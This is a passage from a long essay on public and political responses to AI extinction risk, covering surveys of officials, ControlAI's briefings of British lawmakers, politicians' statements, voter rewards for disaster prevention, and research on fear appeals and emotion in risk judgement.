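Participants also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Fifty-six gave definite answers about both the size of the risk and the acceptable limit. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and another 16% put both in the same range. The report's foreword describes this as a majority of respondents placing the risk at or above what they find acceptable, but it is a majority only of those 56. Of all 111 participants, only about 25 clearly put the risk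 above their limit.

The sample isn't representative of officials, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. Still, these insiders take the danger seriously, and they complain that the government lacks technical expertise, can't test AI systems independently, and has no procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision, rather than that it is numb. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

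### Briefing the British Parliament

Campaigners who brief legislators can observe things that surveys miss, though they have an interest in reporting success. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings that the campaign group ControlAI held with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so they rarely have time to research AI.

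Some of their reasons for doubt resembled the public's. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were fatalistic and asked how a government that couldn't remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something as powerful as AI.

García Martínez found that telling lawmakers AI might cause extinction only made them ask how. He had more success showing them the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. Lawmakers also liked press cuttings, and often asked to keep them. These methods mainly give evidence that other people take the danger seriously, which matters because lawmakers may have to defend the same view in public.

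About one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed agreed to support its campaign statement. According to García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had signed, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the May total at 125. That is about 7% of the roughly 1,700 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

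Supporting the statement commits a politician to fairly little. Supporters say that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, but they don't assert that risk themselves. They do say in their own name that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

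ControlAI had given 126 introductory briefings directly to parliamentarians by February 2026. If one in three had signed, the campaign would have had about 42 supporters, well short of 100, so either the success rate rose a great deal or many signed without a briefing. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread from colleague to colleague. This suggests that many lawmakers had been afraid of looking foolish and became less afraid once others had signed. But AI also advanced quickly over those months, which could have persuaded some of them anyway.

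Even lawmakers who accepted the warning did not always know what to do about it. One interrupted a briefing to ask for practical steps, saying that a person could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now brings these up earlier in each meeting. If a member of Parliament can feel this powerless, it is not surprising that ordinary voters doubt they can make a difference.

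### What politicians say in public

US politicians have become much more willing to talk about AI catastrophe. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The AI model Claude did the initial grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is less certain. Both figures measure stated concern, and a member can take the risk seriously without working on it.

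Some politicians in both parties share the concern. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he didn't have faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place. At the same meeting, the Missouri Republican Eric Burlison asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

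After the warnings that September, a House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place" (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

People around the president have been more dismissive. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomers" had been wrong. He argued that they had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the top companies' models were performing at similar levels. His argument was based on evidence and was fair at the time, but METR's finding that AI now accounts for most of a large speedup at Anthropic has since weakened it.

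Trump has been less consistent. Asked in April 2026 whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch", he answered "there should be", according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* that in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump said his administration was "looking at controls". But he didn't want restrictions that meant "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He also called AI bigger than the internet, so he seems to think the technology is important. He sees a danger both in restricting it and in leaving it alone.

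British ministers tend to treat AI as a security problem. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records three of their statements. In January 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was optimistic but that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks". Asked later about preparations for a loss of control, Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously. When a member asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, which in British emergency planning means a long-running problem rather than a sudden crisis.

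Describing AI risk as a security problem may have practical advantages. Ministers can fund a security agency without defending a forecast that everyone will die, and most people already accept that governments should deal with hackers and terrorists. ControlAI's campaign takes the same approach, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers back its call for Britain to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. But a government that sees the risk this way might prepare well for criminals who misuse AI and hardly at all for an AI that nobody can control.

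### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians who prevent a disaster may get no credit for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the standard evidence for this, studied how American voters respond to spending on natural disasters. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

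Healy and Malhotra compared this spending with votes for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings in each election, disaster damage, and each county's previous vote. Because a few counties received enormous sums, they measured spending as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

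Relief won votes. The coefficient was 0.454, so an increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share by:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

Healy and Malhotra found that about $27,000 of relief spending won one extra vote on average. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. Its estimated coefficient was slightly negative (−0.136), and the margin of error rules out a gain even a sixth as large as that from the same amount of relief.

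Yet preparedness was very good value. They estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million:

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

The benefits continue after that cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar spent, assuming 4% annual interest and that the work loses 6% of its value each year. These figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the single-cycle figure runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and they point out that the next project would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

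Despite the article's title, its tests don't point to short-sightedness as the main reason. Short-sighted voters should respond most to spending just before an election, but the effects were similar over one year and three. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but gave no detectable reward even for relief when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. That is discouraging for AI, because everyone would share the benefit of protection from extinction.

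In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do value prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not what people wanted. In two large national surveys, one with 2,932 adults, most people supported more spending on prevention even when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programs. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and were more likely to reward a hypothetical candidate for it. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed about as often as others.

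Both studies could be right. People learn about a prevention policy when they answer a survey or vote on a ballot measure, but in an ordinary election most voters never hear that somebody strengthened a levee. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, says that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a prevention program, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it.

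AI safety has a political advantage over levees, because the danger has been in the news and large majorities already tell pollsters they want regulation. But a politician who delivered that regulation would still need votes from people who mostly decide based on prices, healthcare and war.

### China and the lobbyists

Competition with China gives officials a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with elections. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The Pentagon evidently knew of the danger of imperfect alignment and judged moving too slowly to be worse.

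More fear wouldn't necessarily reverse that judgement. An official who becomes convinced that AI is extraordinarily powerful has more reason to fear both the technology itself and a Chinese monopoly on it. Some participants in the security survey wanted to concentrate on winning, while others wanted to put resources into something like arms control, even if that meant weaker American systems.

Companies also spend heavily to influence politicians. García Martínez cites figures showing that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than one for every two members of Congress, though many presumably worked on taxes, competition law or warehouses rather than AI. For the 2026 elections, technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, to unseat politicians they considered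 too unfriendly to AI.

Lobbying also affects what politicians know. Several British MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear from someone about the risks.

### Would frightened officials act differently?

The calculation that kept a selfish marcher at home also applies to legislators. A law that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would be worth the same $100,000 to each of them. If each of the 535 members of Congress contributes an equal share to passing it, the selfish benefit to each member of supporting it is:

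$100,000 / 535 ≈ $187

A member of Congress earns $174,000 a year, so a benefit of $187 would justify accepting only about a one-in-a-thousand greater chance of losing a single year's salary. A super PAC's opposition could easily raise the chance by more than that. If the member put the AI risk at a much higher 50%, and the law still removed a tenth of it, the benefit would be about $935. That would still justify accepting only about a one-in-190 greater chance.

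The result is very different for a member who cares about everyone else, because their share of the benefit is then about 150,000 expected lives, which would be worth losing any election for. To see this, they need to believe the estimate and take the multiplication seriously, but they don't need to feel afraid.

Short terms in office discourage politicians from preventing floods more than from preventing extinction. A politician can leave the next flood to a successor, but one who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years expects to die too, whether or not they are still in office. A politician who thinks the danger is 40 years away has no such personal reason to act, and neither can expect much credit for preventing a catastrophe.

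Psychology probably explained much of the inaction in 2024, when most of the parliamentarians ControlAI met barely knew about the danger and early supporters worried about standing alone. But ignorance and embarrassment are easier to overcome than a lack of feeling, since a 45-minute briefing and a list of respectable names were enough to win over about a third of those ControlAI met. With 42 senators now on record, incentives probably explain more of the remaining inaction in Washington. Frost and the congressional staff already expected Congress to fail, and frightening them wouldn't have given them a majority.

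Fear could make more difference in a president than in a legislator. A president who could impose the same policy alone would receive the whole $100,000 of selfish benefit instead of a 535th of it, and could also negotiate with China, which no ordinary legislator can do. Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to 15 months of work inside the government, whereas a junior congressman who asked it would probably have received only a letter in reply.

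## Do frightening messages move people to act?

Few campaigners get the chance to frighten a president, so most try to frighten the public. Jacob Coxon's warning alarmed far more people than any briefing could, but it was incomplete as a fear appeal because it described a terrible threat without giving ordinary readers anything to do about it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether frightening messages work, and they disagree most about what happens when people feel helpless.

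### Controlling the danger or the fear

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which high school students heard one of three lectures on dental hygiene. The most frightening one showed diseased gums and warned that neglected teeth could lead to paralysis or blindness. A week later, a net 8% of the students who heard it had improved their habits, compared with 36% of those who heard the mildest lecture. Many later experiments found that fear helped, and the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain both results in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992).

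In Witte's theory, the extended parallel process model, someone who receives a frightening message first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they are confident about both, they take the action to control the danger. If they aren't, they control their fear instead, and might avoid the subject or decide that the warning is exaggerated. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives another example, in which drivers persuade themselves that they can text safely at the wheel.

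According to this model, more fear can lead to less action. A more serious threat motivates people as long as they feel able to deal with it. Once the threat seems bigger than anything they can do, they start managing their feelings instead of the threat. A person who reads that AI may kill everyone by 2030, and knows of no useful response, might decide that the whole thing is marketing because that is less frightening, or because they read a good article arguing for it. The model can tempt people to treat anybody who rejects a warning as defensive, when some of them just disagree.

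### How large is the effect?

A 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when they came with reassurance about efficacy, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't. That fits the model, but the main analysis didn't separate messages saying that an action works from messages saying that people can do it, as Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) point out in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*.

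The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), is more favorable to frightening messages. It combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, enough to put the average recipient above about 61% of the comparison group. The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. It also found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, although only 21 samples tested this. A warning that AI could kill everyone is presumably already frightening enough that intensifying it would not make it more persuasive.

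An effect of 0.29 is easier to picture as a number of people. Both research teams convert between standard deviations (d) and odds with a rule that can be written as:

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × d)

An effect size of d = 0.29 means the odds of acting rise by a factor of about 1.7. If 10 in every 1,000 readers would have contacted their representative anyway, about 17 would do so after a frightening message, which would be a very good result for a change of wording.

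The average is probably too optimistic, because it mixes what people do with what they think and intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behavior, and the frightening version of its message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

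A tetanus experiment suggests that practical instructions can help turn an intention into an action. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about the disease, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets improved attitudes and intentions, but didn't increase the number of students who got the shot. Adding a campus map and the clinic's hours raised the share who got it from about 3% to 28%, though these percentages are rough because only nine students got a shot. The instructions also seemed to work only when combined with some fear, since they did little for a separate group that received them alone.

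Two studies from the Covid-19 pandemic are discouraging too. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article were no more willing to follow the rules than people who read a milder one. But the more threatening article raised readers' sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so this was a weak test. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* found that perceived threat didn't significantly predict intentions. One explanation in the paper is that people already felt so threatened that feeling slightly more threatened made no difference. Something similar may be true of AI, now that 73% of Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival.

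### Does fear backfire when people feel helpless?

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria and counted only six experiments, all of which varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behavior. In these, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Raising efficacy when the threat was high had an effect of 0.71 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of raising the threat when efficacy was high. When efficacy was low, a greater threat appeared to make behavior worse, a result that *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes as almost significant.

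| Meta-analysis | What it counted | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, 6 studies | Behavior | 0.31 | Negative, almost significant |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín, 158 comparisons | Intentions and behavior | 0.35 | 0.18 |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "without efficacy" means different things across the studies. In the two larger analyses, it mostly means the message didn't mention efficacy. Somebody who reads a frightening leaflet about gum disease already knows how to brush their teeth, so the leaflet can work without telling them. Peters and colleagues, by contrast, compared people with high efficacy and people with low efficacy.

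In one experiment from Tannenbaum and colleagues' database, Jennifer Smalec and Renee Klingle studied messages urging people with bulimia to seek help. Some messages said that asking for help would be easy, and others said it would probably be pretty difficult. Fear increased help-seeking by 1.40 standard deviations when the message said asking would be easy, and reduced it by 0.60 when the message said it would be difficult. But each comparison involved only 22 people, so the reduction could easily be due to chance.

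Bigsby and Albarracín looked at discouraging messages separately. Fear had an average effect of 0.09 when the message said the action was hard, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.23 when the message cast doubt on whether the action worked. So fear didn't backfire on average even with these messages, although many of the experiments measured intentions, which people may not act on. The evidence that fear makes helpless people act less is therefore thin, but there is better evidence that fear works less well on them.

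They also found that telling people the recommended action works made messages more effective, but telling people they were capable of it did not. This comes mostly from comparing different experiments, since only one study varied the two separately. If this holds for AI, campaigners have a problem, because practically everyone knows they can sign a petition but they doubt it would do any good, and an honest campaigner can't promise that it will.

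### From dentists to demonstrations

Most of this research is about people protecting their own health. About 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health topics, and only 13 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Unlike a frightened smoker, who can quit whatever anyone else does, a frightened voter depends on other voters being frightened too and on politicians noticing.

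Frightening messages seem to have less effect when they concern shared problems. Bigsby and Albarracín's average for environmental and social topics was 0.06, so the number of readers per 1,000 who contact their representative would rise from 10 to 11, rather than to 17. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure was 0.24, but their analysis included attitudes, and the figure's uncertainty range included 0.06. Even one extra caller per 1,000 readers could be worthwhile for a campaign that reaches millions, provided the message doesn't put off people who would have called anyway.

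Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages had a larger effect on things people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than on things they have to keep doing (0.21). Fear may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition or call a senator than at getting them to come to meetings for years, which a movement needs them to do.

Vlasceanu and colleagues' 63-country climate experiment also tested a frightening message, a gloomy account of what climate change was doing to the world. It increased the share of participants who said they would post climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the other ten methods. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the comparison group in the tedious number-checking task, though tiredness may again account for some of the difference.

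A similar pattern appeared in September 2026, when Coxon's warning spread very widely and brought in many online sign-ups but few protesters. This wasn't an experiment, and people can only join a protest if they are in the right city on the right day. Still, fear seems to get people to share a warning much more easily than it gets them to attend a protest.

Threats can move people to donate to a political cause they already care about. In *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (2004), Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick reported a field experiment with letters from an abortion-rights group. A letter that emphasized the threat of unwelcome new laws brought in more donations than the standard letter. One that emphasized an opportunity to improve the law led more people to send postcards to the president. The recipients were likely sympathizers who understood what the group did with money,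 a very different audience from strangers who are told that AI might kill them.

### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners have tested which subjects to raise when talking about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last.

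The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to. They did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. Forcing a choice prevents people from calling every message very persuasive, as they often do when they rate messages one by one.

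But the method only ranks the messages against each other. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 5% of readers to contact their representative, and one about extinction would lead 4%. If respondents could sense the difference, they would rank jobs above extinction every time, even though the extinction message worked nearly as well. The scores could look the same if neither message would persuade anybody. People may also be poor judges of what would get them to act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The jobs message might therefore lead many people to retrain but few to contact Congress.

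An average can also hide a committed minority. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Yet a movement doesn't need most people. A message that moved one American adult in 1,000 to campaign would recruit more than 250,000 people, and could still come last in this test. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, themselves included, to act. They conclude, probably rightly, that such people are unusual, but a movement can still start with them.

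Three messages can't represent every way of wording a theme, either. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored around zero, meaning that people picked the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often. Another writer's three messages about extinction might have done better.

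The weapons theme complicates the conclusion that people respond only to everyday harms. It ranked third of six, behind jobs and children, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-designed weapon that kills millions is a catastrophic AI risk and not part of most people's daily lives. So people may be put off by the vagueness of extinction rather than its size. When ControlAI told British lawmakers that AI might cause extinction, they similarly asked how it would happen.

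Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. Their claim about death relies on terror management theory, which failed its most careful test, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between fear appeals that mentioned death and those that didn't. The claim about rapid growth fits poorly with the fact that half of Americans expect superhuman AI within five years. Unfamiliarity is a more plausible explanation, as is the possibility that many respondents didn't believe the messages about extinction.

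The article also argues for a strategy. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public about AI, and it recommends campaigning on jobs and children, then using the public pressure to push for rules that would reduce catastrophic risks too. One such rule would be mandatory safety testing before a model's release, which could catch both a chatbot that harms teenagers and one that helps build a weapon. The article concedes that such a campaign might lead only to age limits on chatbots, and a ranking of messages can't show whether it would lead to the broader rules instead.

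Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But news about a lawsuit would lead people to look up the law, so the rise doesn't show that the story made anyone campaign. The data also end a year before Coxon's warning.

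### What five countries worry about

The strategy draws on a survey the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. As in the American polls, AI ranked low among the world's problems, below war, climate change and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might become romantically involved with an AI.

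Trippenbach and colleagues say that around 60% of people in various polls, including their own, are concerned about losing control of AI. About as many worry about jobs. So if extinction motivates people less than unemployment does, it's probably not because fewer people say they are concerned. People may know what they want a politician to do about a layoff but have no idea what to ask for about a superintelligence.

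The foundation also sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and recommended two as the easiest to mobilize. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, more affluent and worried about society in general. Both groups are unusually likely to take part in politics, but the foundation selected them partly for that reason. Campaigners can use the survey to find politically active people who worry about AI, but it doesn't show whether a message about AI would make them more active.

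### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics fear that the extinction warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

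The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more. This fits the evidence from Covid-19 that a new worry needn't replace an old one. The result also means headlines alone can raise concern about extinction, at least for the few minutes before a survey question. The experiments didn't test whether journalists and legislators, who have limited time, neglect one subject when they take up the other. Critics may be right to worry about that even if readers can be concerned about both.

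### An evening at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would trigger people's defenses. Nate Soares, who wrote the book of that title with Eliezer Yudkowsky, presented its argument to about 180 people at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

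Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest didn't change them. Newcomers changed most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject becoming more worried and none becoming less worried. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less so. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

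So the starkest version of the message didn't drive this audience away. But its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about how everyone might die, and half of them already put the risk at around 50% or more. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the argument's effect from the pressure to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate the change. Soares also helped run the study of his own talk. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers don't reflect any hope that governments would step in.

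Neither Harvard's survey nor the other two AI studies measured whether people acted afterwards. They may not have, since in Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, forecasts raised worry slightly without raising support for any policy. No published experiment on AI risk seems to have measured donations, calls to politicians or votes.

ControlAI's briefings come closer, since about one in three of the lawmakers it met signed a statement. The campaign combined its warning with a specific, easy request, broadly in line with Witte's model. But every lawmaker heard both, so we can't tell how many would have signed without the warning.

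## Does good judgement about the danger require feeling afraid?

A frightening message can get people to sign a statement without helping them judge whether the statement is right. Sam Harris thought it a failing that people, himself included, couldn't feel properly afraid of AI. Whether it is a failing depends on what fear adds to a decision. Many psychologists think people neglect dangers they don't feel, however firmly they believe in them. The rival view is that feelings are a very poor guide to numbers, so people should rely on calculation and procedure instead.

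### Knowing without feeling

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that people respond to a risk both by judging how likely and how bad the outcome is and by feeling something immediately, such as dread. The feeling depends more than the judgement does on how vividly they can picture the outcome, how soon it might happen, and whether they have been through anything like it. When the two conflict, people often act on the feeling.

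People who have been in a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, even after researchers account for how likely they think another disaster is. So something besides that estimate must affect their decision. It may be worry, though experience could also teach them how expensive repairs are. If the reason is worry that comes from experience, people who believe the warnings about AI might still do nothing, because nobody has experienced extinction.

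The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and are also wary of hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Extinction from AI fits most of these descriptions, so we would expect it to be among the dangers people fear most. Yet relatively few Americans say they are very concerned about it. Perhaps the rest can't picture it clearly enough to dread it, or don't think it will happen.

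Slovic also proposed the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by how much they like it. People associate high risk with low benefit, even though real activities with high risks tend to have high benefits, because otherwise nobody would put up with them. In *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, Slovic et al. (2009) gave people information designed to make them feel better or worse about things like nuclear power and food preservatives, and their judgements of both risk and benefit changed.

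Someone who enjoys using a chatbot might therefore think extinction from AI is less likely, even though a very capable AI could be both more useful and more dangerous. But enjoying AI can't fully explain the low concern, since YouGov found in 2023 that people who often used AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never did.

### The card game

The most famous evidence that good decisions need emotion comes from people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The neuroscientists Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had them play a card game for imaginary money, drawing from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks contained occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall.

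Healthy players learned to avoid the $100 decks. The patients also avoided them after a big loss, but went back sooner and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Healthy players started to sweat slightly before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients didn't. Damasio concluded that such bodily warnings are essential to good decisions.

Loewenstein and colleagues accept much of this but point out that the brain damage might have impaired something else too. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found evidence of that in 2005. In the original game, the $100 decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy players. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland found that healthy players could usually explain which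 decks were better by the time they were choosing well, so they may not have needed a bodily hunch.

A lack of fear can even be profitable. In 2005 Baba Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best strategy was to bet every time. Healthy players bet in only 58% of rounds because they were afraid of losing, while patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% and ended up with more money.

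Fear helps when it happens to lead people to the right response. According to *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, analytic reasoning can't be effective unless emotion guides it. That seems right in the sense that someone who cared about nothing would have no reason to calculate anything, but people don't seem to need to be frightened of a danger to deal with it sensibly.

### Multiplying instead

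Nate Soares, who later argued at Harvard that superintelligence would kill everyone, wrote in 2014 about what to do when feelings don't scale. In his essay *On Caring*, a student named Daniel hears about an oil spill and imagines finding a single oiled bird on a beach. He decides he would give three minutes or $3 to save it. He then multiplies and finds that saving about 17,000 birds would be worth $50,000 to him, though he feels far less concern than that figure implies.

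Daniel doesn't give the money to the birds, because he realizes by the same arithmetic that poverty, disease and the future of humanity matter even more. Soares thinks human feelings can cope with about 150 people but can't expand to billions. He believes unusually generous people have learned not to use their feelings as a measure of how much a problem matters, and that their feelings are no stronger than everyone else's.

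Soares is probably right that feelings are a bad measure. In an experiment described in Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic*, people who read newspaper articles about a disaster with 10,000 victims felt no sadder than people who read about one with five. Reflection may help. The Psychologist reports that in Schubert, Caviola and Faber's experiments, people who were better at overriding a wrong gut answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But calculation doesn't automatically change priorities. Teaching people about expected values made no difference to how high Coleman and colleagues' participants ranked extinction.

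Soares's method also starts with a feeling, because Daniel has to picture one bird to decide what it is worth. Soares still treats emotion as a motive, too, writing that people who want to change the world need a certain desperation. *On 'On Caring'* is an admiring reply, but it rejects many of the essay's intuitions. Multiplication will persuade only people who think the ten-thousandth bird matters as much as the first.

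Procedures depend even less on feeling. Somebody had to care about crashes to write an aircraft maintenance checklist, but a mechanic works through the same steps whether or not he feels afraid of a crash.

### Can fear fit a 5% chance of extinction?

Harris's charge that people's feelings about AI are wrong could mean that the feelings are inaccurate or that they are bad to have. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson drew this distinction in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000). An emotion is fitting if it presents its object accurately, as fear does when the object is dangerous, whether or not the emotion is good to have. If someone tells a funny joke at a funeral, amusement is fitting, but it would still be better not to laugh.

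In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) describes the danger that fear responds to as a probability of harm to something valuable. That probability can be small. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines a lottery with 1,000 slips of paper, one of which condemns you to lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety would clearly be fitting, and Fritz thinks it would be even with 100,000 slips. If the chance of extinction is 5%, extinction is 50 times as likely as the penalty in the first lottery, and much worse. So if the evidence supports the 5% estimate, fear is fitting, and a person can reasonably be afraid of extinction while expecting it not to happen.

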